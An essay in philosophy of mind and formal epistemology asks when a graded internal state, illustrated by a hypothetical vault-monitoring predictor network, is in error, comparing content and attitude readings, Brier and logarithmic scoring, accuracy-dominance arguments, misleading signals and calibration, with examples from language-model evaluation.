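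A single state with several probabilities would be better evidence that probability belongs to what is represented. Suppose a network represented an intruder as a man in a red coat, with a probability of 0.9 for the color and 0.6 for the sex. One overall strength could not express both numbers, so they would have to belong to parts of the content. Gross knows of no clear example in models of perception, and points out that two separate states, each with its own strength, would not be enough. Shea mentions an experiment with moving dots in which people seemed to assign different probabilities to different parts of the display, but it is unclear whether they represented the display in a single state.

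Shea suggests that a state has a probabilistic content when its match with the world systematically explains the success and failure of an animal's actions, and that otherwise the probability belongs to the attitude. Suppose a state occurred during learning when objects were moving at an average of 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10. Later the average falls to 95 and the standard deviation rises to 15. If the state represents the old distribution, the distance between the two distributions should explain how often the animal's actions fail, or by how much.

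The controller that used *r* as 0.4 seems to pass the test, since the gap between 0.4 and 0.1 explains its wasted inspections. But Shea also allows the match to be with a plain fact, such as whether there was a theft. This makes the test less useful for telling the readings apart, because a degree of confidence far from the truth can explain a failure just as well. Shea takes seriously the possibility that, for states simpler than human thoughts, there is no fact about which reading is correct.

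### Credences as beliefs about probability

Philosophers have had the same dispute about human credences. Most take a credence to be a degree of belief, which is the attitude reading. In *Belief about Probability* (2024), Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that a credence of 0.1 in rain is an ordinary belief that the probability of rain is 0.1. They mean evidential probability, which is how probable a claim is given a body of evidence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to toss a two-headed or a two-tailed coin next. After the first toss, the objective chance of heads on the second is either 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is 1/2 for someone who doesn't know the first result.

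A defender of this view has to say whose evidence matters. If people's credences were about their own evidence, two forecasters with different data who gave rain 0.9 and 0.1 could both be right, and they would not disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that the truth of a credence depends on evidence, although the credence is not *about* evidence. In the same way, the truth of a child's belief that it is noon depends on a time zone, even if the child has never heard of time zones. Anyone assessing a credence should use all the evidence they themselves have at the time.

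In the vault case, then, an owner who knows only that the camera flickered should judge the predictor's 0.1 to be true. If the owner examines the stone the next morning and finds a fake, a swap is certain on the owner's new evidence, so the owner should now judge last night's 0.1 to be false, however reasonable it was. On the content reading, 0.1 is therefore an error in hindsight on the ten nights of the thefts, but also on the other ninety, because it is equally false once the owner knows that the diamond is genuine. On a night with a swap, 0.99 would also be as false as 0.1 on this reading, whereas on the attitude reading it can count as almost right.

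Putting probabilities in the content of a belief makes complicated thoughts easier to explain. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) imagines Amy, who is expecting a package. She thinks that delivery is 50 percent likely if it is at least twice as likely that her mailman is back from vacation as that the post office has lost the package. This is one belief with a complicated content on the content reading, whereas the attitude reading seems to require a special attitude to three claims at once, though one could also treat the thought as a constraint on all of Amy's credences together.

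The best-known objection to the view is the inscrutable evidence argument, which Lennertz illustrates with another story about Amy. She knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of a huge prime number, $2^{82{,}589{,}933} - 1$, is 1 or 3. A prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and arithmetic settles which. Amy therefore knows that, on her evidence, the probability of delivery is either 0 or 1. She hasn't done the calculation, so her credence is 0.5. But she does not believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, so her credence cannot be that belief. (The number in fact ends in 1, because the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in a cycle of four.)

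Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a similar case, in which a meteorologist has data that make rain either very likely or very unlikely but has taken a drug that impairs the ability to interpret them. They reply that the meteorologist's total evidence includes the fact about the drug, and that 1/2 may be the right probability given all that evidence. This reply is less convincing for Amy, because the usual mathematics of probability gives every logical truth a probability of 1 whatever the evidence. The reply would therefore require a notion of evidential probability that departs from this rule.

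Lennertz instead gives up the assumption that a credence must be a *belief* about probability. People often accept something for a particular purpose without believing it, as when they use Newton's laws to predict where a water balloon will land. A diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when calculating a tip may settle on $50 to get the bill paid, knowing it is wrong. Amy can likewise accept a probability of 0.5 when deciding whether to ask a neighbor to look for the package. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is a credence or only leads Amy to act as if she had one.

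A network may be in a similar position if the footage contains enough detail to prove a swap, such as a changed reflection in the glass, but the network has too few layers to work this out. If *r* is about the probability given all of the footage, then 0.1 is false, although it may be the best value the network can compute. If 0.1 is only a working assumption, its falsity need not be a mistake, any more than it was for the diner. Lennertz's reply thus keeps probability in the content of a credence but weakens the link between false content and error.

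### Correctness without truth

Yalcin (2007) proposes a more general notion of representation, in which truth conditions are a special case of "probability conditions". A truth condition divides the ways the world could be into those that make a state true and those that don't. We can think of a probability condition as dividing probability assignments instead. A plain belief that there was a swap fits only assignments that give "swapped" a probability of 1, while *r* fits those that give it 0.1. A graded state can then represent something without being true or false.

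But this does not determine when the state is wrong, because we still need to know which assignment is correct. It could be the one that matches the objective chances, the one that matches the probabilities on some body of evidence, or the one that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Buchanan and Dogramaci make the related complaint that Sarah Moss's theory of probabilistic contents implies only that the belief that rain is likely is true if and only if rain is likely.

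Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* describes a science that works without classifying credences as true or false. Bayesian models treat the brain as assigning credences to hypotheses and revising those credences as evidence arrives. Someone who wrongly thinks a coin is fair may have a credence of 0.5 in heads when the chance is 0.3. Rescorla says that this credence differs from the chance, but that credences do not have to match objective probabilities. The hypotheses can be true or false, and so can the estimate that the system finally adopts.

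For example, people who navigate by keeping track of their own movement tend to overshoot their destination. One model explains this by a prior, or initial set of credences, that favors slow speeds and so leads people to underestimate how far they have gone. Similarly, a prior that favors light from above produces wrong estimates of shape when the light comes from below. In Rescorla's terms, the estimates are inaccurate because the prior is poorly calibrated to the surroundings. In the vault, the corresponding estimate would be the controller's conclusion that the diamond is safe. That conclusion would be false on ten nights, even though the probability of 0.1 behind it was well suited to the rate of theft.

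### Testing a network

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, propose a way to test whether an internal state represents a probability. They identify two obstacles. First, a state that seems to represent uncertainty may represent only its cause, so *r* might just represent a flicker, with the controller supplying the 0.1. Second, almost any behavior on a single task fits some probabilistic model. A driver who estimates a car's speed by averaging a measurement with the usual speed on that road may be following a rule of thumb, but the average is also the most probable value under suitable assumptions about measurement error.

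The first part of their test, source invariance, requires the state to be the same whatever causes the uncertainty. Suppose thefts also occur on one in ten nights with dust on the lens. If the predictor's state is the same for dust as for a flicker, it probably encodes the probability of a theft and not a fault in the camera. Researchers could also train a probe to read the probability of theft on nights with a flicker, then test it on nights with dust. The state should also be specific to theft, so it should not change with uncertainty about something unrelated, such as tomorrow's weather.

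The second part, probabilistic transfer, tests whether later processing uses the state correctly in a new task. In one proposed experiment, people judge whether an arrow points clockwise or counterclockwise of some stripes, and can take a small guaranteed reward when they are unsure. The experimenters infer from these choices what probabilities people would have to be using. They then remove the guaranteed reward, make one answer worth more, and train people on the new task under only a few viewing conditions. If people are using probabilities, those inferred from the first task should predict their choices under all the other conditions.

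Using probabilities leads to especially distinctive predictions in some tasks. Suppose someone learned to predict the square of a speed while the speeds were clearly visible. In fog, the person's probabilities for the speed have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected square is then $10^2 + 2^2 = 104$, whereas squaring the best single estimate gives 100. We would have little reason to expect 104 from a system that did not use probabilities.

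The evidence from brains is incomplete by this standard. Van Bergen and colleagues found differences between trials with the same stimulus, but Lippl and colleagues point out that the brain's estimate of contrast could still have varied. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* reports that uncertainty decoded from visual cortex was higher when contrast was lower, and that it predicted people's behavior. This adds a second source of uncertainty, but a state that represented contrast itself would also change with contrast. According to Lippl and colleagues, *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* shows source invariance in macaques, but the experiment did not examine how the animals used the information. Lippl and colleagues find some evidence of transfer in an experiment by Whiteley and Sahani, whose subjects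 took unequal rewards into account almost optimally without immediate feedback.

The test is easier to apply to a network, since researchers can record all its activations and retrain the parts that use them. It is also needed there, because a component's label does not establish what the component does. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses its input into an internal code that its designers define as a probability distribution. Lippl and colleagues note that other ways of keeping the code simple can work about as well, so the network may not be using the distribution as a probability. A network might also develop probabilities in training even without such a component.

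Passing both parts of the test would be good evidence that 0.1 is a probability in the network's computation, but it would not decide between the content and attitude readings, because on both the number will be the same whatever the source of uncertainty and will work in new tasks. A network that tracks two quantities could provide evidence for a difference. Shea imagines a system that at first gives six options equal probability but is very uncertain about this, and after many samples becomes reasonably sure that each has a probability of 1/6.

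In the vault, one predictor might have observed 10 flickers and 1 theft, and another 1,000 flickers and 100 thefts. Both assign a probability of 0.1 to a theft at the next flicker. If that flicker brings a theft and they simply update the frequency, the first moves to 2 in 11, or 0.18, while the second stays at about 0.10. Suppose researchers found a separate internal quantity that controlled how quickly the predictor revised its 0.1, and could alter that quantity without changing the inspections the controller ordered. It would be natural to treat 0.1 as part of the content and the other quantity as the strength with which the predictor holds it. But Shea notes that the second quantity could be a further content, about the system's own reliability.

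If *r* has only one number, the two readings seem to describe the same computation, and Shea's suspicion that there is no fact about which is correct is plausible. Under either reading, we can then compare 0.1 with the theft itself or with some probability of theft, and whether *r* was wrong on the night of a swap depends on which we choose.

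## Error as distance from the truth

Over a hundred flickers, the average plain distance from the truth was 0.18 for a credence of 0.1 and 0.42 for a credence of 0.4. But a predictor that always gave 0 would do better than both, because it would be off by 1 on ten nights and by 0 on the other ninety, for an average of 0.1. Plain distance therefore gives a better score to complete certainty that there was no theft than to the credence that matches how often thefts happen. Inaccuracy is the distance of a credence from the truth value, and the usual measures of it avoid this result.

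### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule sets a penalty based on a stated probability and what happened. The Brier rule, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to assess forecasts, squares the distance between the probability and the truth. If someone gives a claim the probability $x$, the penalty is $(1-x)^2$ if the claim is true and $x^2$ if it is false. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\ln x$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-x)$ if it is false. The rules differ most at the extremes, since the Brier penalty for a single claim never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty for giving a true claim a probability of 0 is infinite.

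Suppose that someone's credence in a claim is $p$ and that she states the probability $x$. Her expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on what she states, and $(x-p)^2$ is zero only if $x = p$. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest only when she states her actual credence, which makes the Brier rule strictly proper. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty is $-p\ln x - (1-p)\ln(1-x)$, and the slope of this, $-p/x + (1-p)/(1-x)$, is zero only at $x = p$. For plain distance, the expected penalty is $p + (1-2p)x$. If $p$ is below 1/2, this is lowest at $x = 0$, which is why stating certainty gave the lowest expected penalty in the vault example.

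The table shows how several fixed answers would score on the 100 nights with a flicker.

| Probability of "swapped" | Brier penalty, swap | Brier penalty, no swap | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | infinite |

No other fixed number gives a lower average error than 0.1 under either rule. Yet on each night with a swap, any higher number would have been closer to the truth. The predictor can't use this fact, because nothing in state *r* distinguishes those ten nights from the other ninety. Moving from 0.1 to 0.4 would reduce the error by 0.45 on each of the ten nights, or 4.5 in total, but increase it by 0.15 on each of the other ninety, or 13.5 in total.

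A low average Brier penalty can mislead when the event is rare. Over all 1,000 nights, the predictor averages 0.009, only slightly lower than the 0.0099 a predictor would average by giving 0.01 every night without using the camera.

Language models are also trained with a scoring rule. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which a model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token. Training then adjusts the model slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The standard penalty is the logarithmic rule, applied to the probability the model gave that token.

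This rule encourages honest probabilities about text, not about the world the text describes. If a guard's logbook reads "the diamond is safe" on a night when the diamond was fake, a model that strongly expected the word "safe" gets the lowest penalty. Such a model may still have internal states that track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that tracking the truth may help a model predict text well, just as humans came to track the truth about some things even though evolution selected them for reproducing. But a low pretraining loss does not measure how accurate those internal states are.

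### The argument from accuracy

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argues that distance from the truth is the basic standard for credences. A full belief is either right or wrong, but a credence can be closer to the truth or further from it. The difference resembles that between guessing and estimating how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats. If he gets three, guesses of two and nine are equally wrong, but two is a better estimate than nine. It can even be sensible to estimate 3.27 hits, although nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which can only be 0 or 1. Someone who gives rain a credence of 0.3 is hedging to avoid being off by a lot.

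*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew, 2018) summarizes a 2016 book that treats accuracy as the only fundamental epistemic value a credence can have. The ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and credences are better the closer they are to this ideal. Pettigrew argues that squared distance is the right measure of closeness because it alone has all the properties such a measure should have. He combines this account with a principle from decision theory, that it is irrational to choose an option if some alternative is better however things turn out. A theorem then shows that credences that break the laws of probability always have such an alternative.

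Joyce gives an example that we can transfer to the vault. Suppose a predictor gives "swapped" 0.6 and "not swapped" 0.2, although the two should add up to 1. Compare it with a predictor that gives 0.7 and 0.3, and average the Brier penalties for the two claims:

| Credences | Penalty if swapped | Penalty if not swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | (0.16 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.10 | (0.36 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.50 |
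| 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09 | (0.49 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.49 |

The second predictor is more accurate whether or not there was a swap, so its credences dominate those of the first. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the pairs that add up to 1 form a line segment between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second predictor's point, (0.7, 0.3), is the nearest point on that segment to the first predictor's, (0.6, 0.2). By Pythagoras's theorem, the second point is therefore closer to both truths, and the reduction in squared distance is the same for each.

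If the scoring rule is strictly proper, credences that obey the laws of probability are never dominated, meaning that no alternative has a lower penalty in every possible case. Such an alternative would also have a lower expected penalty, whatever probabilities we used to calculate the expectation. But strict propriety means that when we calculate the expectation using credences that obey the laws of probability, those same credences have the lowest expected penalty.

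The mathematics comes from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who imagined a miser paying money according to the score. Joyce replaced the money with inaccuracy because losing money is a practical failing, which is not obviously related to whether beliefs fit the facts.

The argument depends on the choice of measure. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), applies plain distance to the throw of a fair die. Someone who gives each of the six faces a credence of 1/6 has an average penalty of 10/36, or 0.28, whichever face comes up. Someone who gives each face a credence of 0 has an average penalty of only 1/6, or 0.17, although one of the faces has to come up. Joyce concludes that a measure cannot be right if it gives a lower penalty to contradictory credences than to the obviously correct ones. He therefore requires that no coherent credences be dominated. He proves that every incoherent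 set of credences is dominated by a coherent one, given this requirement, a penalty that always falls as credences move closer to the truth, and some technical conditions.

Aaron Bronfman objected that each reasonable measure may have its own better replacements for the same incoherent credences, with no replacement that is better on every measure. In Joyce's illustration, one theory of well-being implies that a Bostonian would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy, and another implies the reverse. Both imply that somewhere in Australia would be better than Boston, but it doesn't follow that the Bostonian should move to Australia. Joyce replied that the objection fails if a single measure is correct in each context, even if we don't know which.

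Pettigrew also argues in the other direction, from the success of these proofs to the claim that accuracy is what matters. The main rival view is evidentialism, which holds that a credence should match the support the evidence gives. Evidentialists can easily explain why credences should obey the laws of probability, follow known chances, and change in the standard way when new evidence arrives. If accuracy can explain all this too, evidentialism loses an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* offers a similar reply, but notes that evidentialists are harder to answer than people who value coherence for its own sake, because evidentialists accept principles well beyond the laws of probability.

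These arguments support inaccuracy as a measure of how good a set of credences is, but the dominance argument does not show that anything is wrong with state *r*. Giving 0.1 to "swapped" and 0.9 to "not swapped" is coherent, and so is giving them 0.99 and 0.01. Dominance cannot identify misrepresentation because it identifies credences that are defective however the facts turn out, and whether credences misrepresent depends on the facts. We need the penalty itself to find an error on a particular night, and the dominance argument does not imply that a high penalty is a misrepresentation.

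Herrmann and Levinstein have a more practical reason for using truth as the standard when looking for beliefs in a language model. They want to explain why the model performs well, and true beliefs explain success better than beliefs that are merely reasonable given the evidence. Reasonableness is also harder to test, since it is unclear which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. They therefore require a model's credences, if it has any, to be accurate by a strictly proper scoring rule. But this requirement applies to a whole set of claims on which the model should do well, so a model could meet it and still be far from the truth about some of them.

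### From inaccurate to wrong

A credence of 0.99 in a truth is slightly inaccurate, with a Brier penalty of 0.0001. If any inaccuracy counted as misrepresentation, "misrepresents" would mean little more than "is not certain of the truth", because a graded state would misrepresent the world unless it gave 1 to a truth or 0 to a falsehood. State *r* would misrepresent the world on all hundred nights, and so would almost every other state of a predictor that was uncertain about anything.

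A threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong result for a fair die. Under this rule, a state misrepresents if it gives a truth less than 0.5 or a falsehood more than 0.5. A predictor that gives each face 1/6 would therefore misrepresent the outcome of every throw, although nobody could do better without seeing the future. State *r* would be wrong on the ten nights with a swap and right on the other ninety, as one would expect if it had to answer yes or no.

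Setting a threshold for the total penalty doesn't help. The Brier penalties for the six faces add up to 25/36 + 5/36, or 0.83, however the die lands, so the predictor is wrong on every throw if the threshold is below this and never wrong if it is above.

A threshold also ignores most differences in degree between credences. Suppose the penalty is 1 for being on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 for being on the right side. Someone whose credence in a swap is 0.1 then has an expected penalty of 0.1 whether she states 0, 0.1 or 0.4. The rule is therefore no longer strictly proper, and it scores only the yes/no answer that the credence supports. That answer can be false without the probability behind it being false, as with the controller's conclusion that the diamond is safe.

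It seems better to accept that inaccuracy comes in degrees, with no threshold at which misrepresentation begins. An estimate of 3.27 hits is close if the player gets three and poor if he gets nine, and there is no further question of whether it was false. Similarly, *r* has an inaccuracy of 0.81 on a night with a swap and 0.01 on a night without one. This fits the attitude reading of *r*.

One disadvantage is that the same penalty can have different causes. A predictor might assign a probability of 0.1 to a swap that really happened because nothing in the footage set this night apart from the others, or because a thief fed it forged footage of an untouched diamond. The Brier penalty is 0.81 in both cases. Joyce calls measures of this kind extensional, meaning that only the credences and the truth values affect the score. Critics reply that other things should count too, such as how informative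 a claim is or how likely it was to be true. Defenders can answer that these affect whether a credence is justified or impressive, but not whether it is accurate. If the defenders are right, accuracy alone cannot distinguish a deceived predictor from one that lacks information.

### Being close to the actual world

A credence can also come near the truth by favoring possibilities that resemble it, a kind of closeness philosophers call verisimilitude. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) imagines two people with different credences about how many planets the solar system has. Vera puts all her credence in an answer that is wrong but close. Aggie has more credence than Vera in the right answer, but also a great deal in an answer that is far off.

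Suppose Aggie gives probability 0.2 to the true number of planets, eight, and 0.8 to one, while Vera is certain that there are seven. If we add up the Brier penalties for claims of the form "there are exactly *n* planets", Aggie has 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 and Vera has 1 + 1 = 2, so Aggie is more accurate. For claims of the form "there are at least *n* planets", Vera is more accurate. Aggie gives only 0.2 to each of the seven true claims from "at least two" to "at least eight", for a total penalty of 4.48, while Vera is wrong only about "at least eight", for a total of 1.

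Counting true beliefs would not settle which set of claims to use. There are eight planets, but someone certain there are seven and someone certain there is one are right about the same number of propositions, if we include odd ones such as "there are either one or eight planets". Hilary Greaves and David Wallace therefore suggested giving some propositions more weight than others, which would make verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, part of accuracy rather than a separate value.

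Graham Oddie argued that no proper scoring rule could value verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another divides her credence equally between two and four, so each puts all her credence in answers that are off by one. On Oddie's account, a measure that values verisimilitude must count the first person as at least as accurate as the second. But the Brier rule gives the second a lower total penalty, both for claims that there are exactly a given number of planets (1.5 against 2) and for claims that there are at least a given number (0.5 against 1). Schoenfield replies that a measure can value verisimilitude and other things, including how evenly people spread their credence over false answers. She proves that suitably weighted proper rules favor credences closer to the truth when other features, including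 this evenness, are held equal.

Without propriety, people could have a reason to adjust their credences for the sake of verisimilitude. Schoenfield describes someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one. If there are eight, it would be better to have the 0.1 on seven, because seven is closer to eight than one is. But on the Brier rule for "at least" claims, this person expects a penalty of 0.63 if they keep their credences and 0.69 if they move the 0.1 to seven, so they have no reason to move it.

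If the only claim we assess is "swapped", one wrong answer can't be closer to the truth than another, but it can be if we describe the night in more detail. Suppose a thief might also break in and tamper with the camera without touching the diamond. On a night with a swap, one predictor gives 0.1 to a swap and 0.9 to tampering alone. Another gives 0.1 to a swap and 0.9 to an undisturbed vault. Both receive a penalty of 0.81 for the swap. But the first correctly gives a probability of 1 to a break-in, while the second gives it only 0.1 and receives a further penalty of 0.81. How wrong a predictor is about the whole night therefore depends on which claims we assess and how much weight we give them. Neither the scoring rule nor the predictor's state determines those choices.

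### Moving the wrong way

We could ask whether a state brought the probabilities closer to the truth, instead of how far the state is from it. In *Signals*, Brian Skyrms defines misinformation by how a signal changes the probabilities, which he records in an informational vector. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of any other state.

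On a night with a swap, *r* raises the probability of "swapped" from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowers that of "not swapped" from 0.99 to 0.9. Both probabilities move toward the truth, so *r* is not misinformation, although they are still far from it. On the ninety nights with a harmless flicker, the same changes move away from the truth, so *r* is misinformation. A threshold of 0.5 gives the opposite verdict in both cases.

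Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that Skyrms's definition counts too much as misinformation when there are three or more possibilities. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities for the three cups go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is under it has gone up. By Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only learned that the ball is not under the third cup.

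The definition also allows two pieces of misinformation to add up to a clear improvement. Suppose the ball is under the first cup. One piece of evidence changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which raises the second cup's probability. Another piece then changes them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which raises the third cup's probability. Each counts as misinformation, but together they make the truth more probable and both falsehoods less probable.

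Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the probabilities less accurate as a whole. This definition avoids both problems. Finding nothing under the third cup lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.67 to 0.5, and the two pieces of evidence lower it from 0.67 to 0.56 and then to 0.375. Fallis and Lewis do not commit to the Brier rule, because the measures that philosophers have proposed agree about these cases.

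The case is harder when a signal rightly rules out one falsehood but makes another much more likely. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers, and signal their type to males. Terrestrial and amphibious females each use their own signal seven times out of nine and the other's signal twice out of nine. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male's probabilities become 7/9 for terrestrial, 2/9 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. He has correctly ruled out the aquatic type, but his probability for the true type has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9.

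To show that the signal is misleading on every proposed measure, Fallis and Lewis compare both sets of probabilities with a third set, (2/3, 1/3, 0). The male's new probabilities are clearly worse than the third set because they give less to the truth and more to a falsehood. His original probabilities are at least as good as the third set because they give the same 1/3 to the truth and spread the rest more evenly. So his new probabilities are further from the truth than his original ones.

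Skyrms used misinformation to define deception, which requires in addition that the sender benefit at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis agree that deceptive signals are misleading signals that benefit the sender, though they do not think that the receiver must lose. They reject two alternatives that leave out the requirement that the signal mislead:

- Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a deceptive use of a signal is one that would undermine the signaling system if it became more common. In the example, the male responds to either signal by taking the female to the beach, which is the best outcome for her. He would still do so if amphibious females always sent the terrestrial signal, so Godfrey-Smith's test does not count this signal as deceptive. The test does count an amphibious female's honest signal as deceptive, because if she sent it much more often the male would take her to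 the water instead.
- Gregory McWhirter proposed that deception is a use of a signal that departs from how the population uses it. But if all the females follow the same misleading strategy, none of them departs from it. A sender can also depart from common usage by being more precise than others, and still bring the receiver closer to the truth.

Fallis and Lewis accept a drawback of their proposal. Once predatory fireflies have an established practice of imitating the mating flash, the flash only rules out the possibility that no firefly is signaling. It raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion. The flash therefore makes the male's probabilities more accurate even when a predator sends it, so on their proposal it is neither misleading nor deceptive. For Skyrms and Barrett, a predator's flash is false because it means "receptive female". The two views need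 not conflict, since a signal with false content can still bring a receiver's probabilities closer to the truth. A signal can therefore misrepresent the world without being misleading in Fallis and Lewis's sense.

In the vault there are only two possibilities, so Skyrms's definition and that of Fallis and Lewis always agree. Measured against the rate of theft on all nights, *r* is informative when there has been a swap and misleading when there has not:

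| | Brier penalty at 0.01 | Brier penalty at 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.9801 | 0.81 | 0.1701 lower |
| No swap | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 higher |

Over the hundred flickers, the improvements add up to 1.70 and the losses to 0.89, so relying on *r* is worthwhile even though it misleads nine times out of ten.

Whether *r* misleads also depends on the probabilities the owner held before learning it. An owner who knew nothing about the rate of theft might begin with a credence of 0.5. For this owner, learning the predictor's 0.1 raises the penalty from 0.25 to 0.81 on a night with a swap and lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 on a night without one. The same state with the same probability now misleads on the ten nights with a swap and informs on the ninety without. The inaccuracy of *r*, however, depends only on its own probability and on what happened to the diamond.

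## Error as failure of calibration

No other fixed number would have done better overall, so some readers may doubt that state *r* was really wrong on the ten nights with a swap. They may prefer calibration as the standard of error. A set of probabilities is calibrated if, for every number *x*, a fraction *x* of the claims given probability *x* are true. With one swap in every ten flickers, *r* meets this standard exactly.

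*r* can be miscalibrated only if something other than the frequency of thefts makes it a state of 0.1 confidence, such as how the controller uses it. If that frequency set the degree of confidence, *r* would be calibrated by definition.

Calibration is a property of a set of states, not of any single state. On a single night the frequency of swaps is either 0 or 1, so no probability in between could match it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call calibration a property of a population. In their example, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, although nobody knows in advance which of its answers are right. We can say at most that *r* on a particular night belongs to a calibrated set.

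Even a hundred cases may be too few for the observed frequency to match the predicted chance exactly. If each flicker had an independent 0.1 chance of coinciding with a theft, a hundred flickers would coincide with exactly ten thefts only about 13 percent of the time. So in samples of this size, a predictor that always gave the true chance would usually look slightly miscalibrated.

### Three predictors

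The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the average Brier penalty into three parts, one of which is miscalibration. To derive them, we group the nights by the probability that the predictor gave. Suppose that group $k$ contains a fraction $w_k$ of the nights, that the predictor gave "swapped" the probability $f_k$ on all of them, and that there was a swap on a fraction $o_k$. The average penalty within the group is

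$$o_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-o_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

This is the equation that showed the Brier rule to be strictly proper, with a frequency in place of a credence. The first term on the right is the group's miscalibration, and the second is the variation that remains inside the group. Averaged over all groups, the remaining variation equals the variation in the whole set minus the variation between groups. If $o$ is the overall frequency of swaps, then

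$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate nights with a swap from nights without one. Base uncertainty depends only on how common swaps are, so it is the same for every predictor that forecasts the same nights.

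Three predictors assign a probability to "swapped" on each of the hundred nights with a flicker. Predictor A always gives 0.1. Predictor B also has a microphone, which picks up a noise on 20 of the nights, including all ten with a swap. B gives 0.5 on those 20 nights and 0 on the other 80. Predictor C always gives 0.4.

| Predictor | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier penalty |
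|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A gives all hundred nights the same probability, while B correctly rules out a swap on 80 of them. C is badly miscalibrated, yet its forecast is closer to the truth than A's on each of the ten nights with a swap. So a predictor can be calibrated and still provide little information about individual nights, and a miscalibrated one can be more accurate on the nights that matter most to the owner.

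Miscalibration is also the easiest fault to repair. Anyone who knows C's record can read every 0.4 as 0.1, which turns C into A. Turning A into B requires the microphone, so relabeling isn't enough.

Calibration does detect an error that mutual information missed. After an engineer crossed the predictor's wires, the predictor gave "swapped" a probability of 0 on the 100 nights with a flicker and 0.1 on the 900 quiet nights. The mutual information and the resolution stayed the same. But swaps happened on a tenth of the flicker nights and none of the quiet ones, so the predictor's miscalibration rose from 0 to 0.01.

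### Calibration as the counterpart of truth

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *Calibration* (1983) that matching the frequencies vindicates a credence in the way that truth vindicates a belief. In a later example of his, a forecaster announces that the probability of rain that day is 0.8. Whether or not it rains, that one outcome doesn't settle whether 0.8 was a good forecast. To find out, we have to check whether, over a longer record, it rained on four-fifths of the days given a 0.8 chance of rain.

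The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains that calibration also gives a reason for credences to obey the laws of probability. Frequencies obey those laws automatically. If there is a swap on 10 nights out of 100, there is no swap on the other 90, so the two frequencies sum to 1. A predictor that gave "swapped" 0.6 and "not swapped" 0.2 every night could not be calibrated on both claims, however often swaps occurred. The accuracy argument reached the same conclusion with truth as the goal instead of frequency.

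The same reasoning can expose miscalibration when nobody knows the right answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with a probability. For each of 160 items, they defined three labels, exactly one of which applied, and asked Jev about each label separately. The right answer was therefore "yes" for exactly a third of the questions, but Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.38. A calibrated model's average probability must equal the fraction of claims that are true, so Jev was miscalibrated on these questions. Li and colleagues also warn that calibration on one form of question does not ensure that a model's answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a model might give 0.7 to "the evidence supports this claim" and 0.6 to "the evidence does not support this claim".

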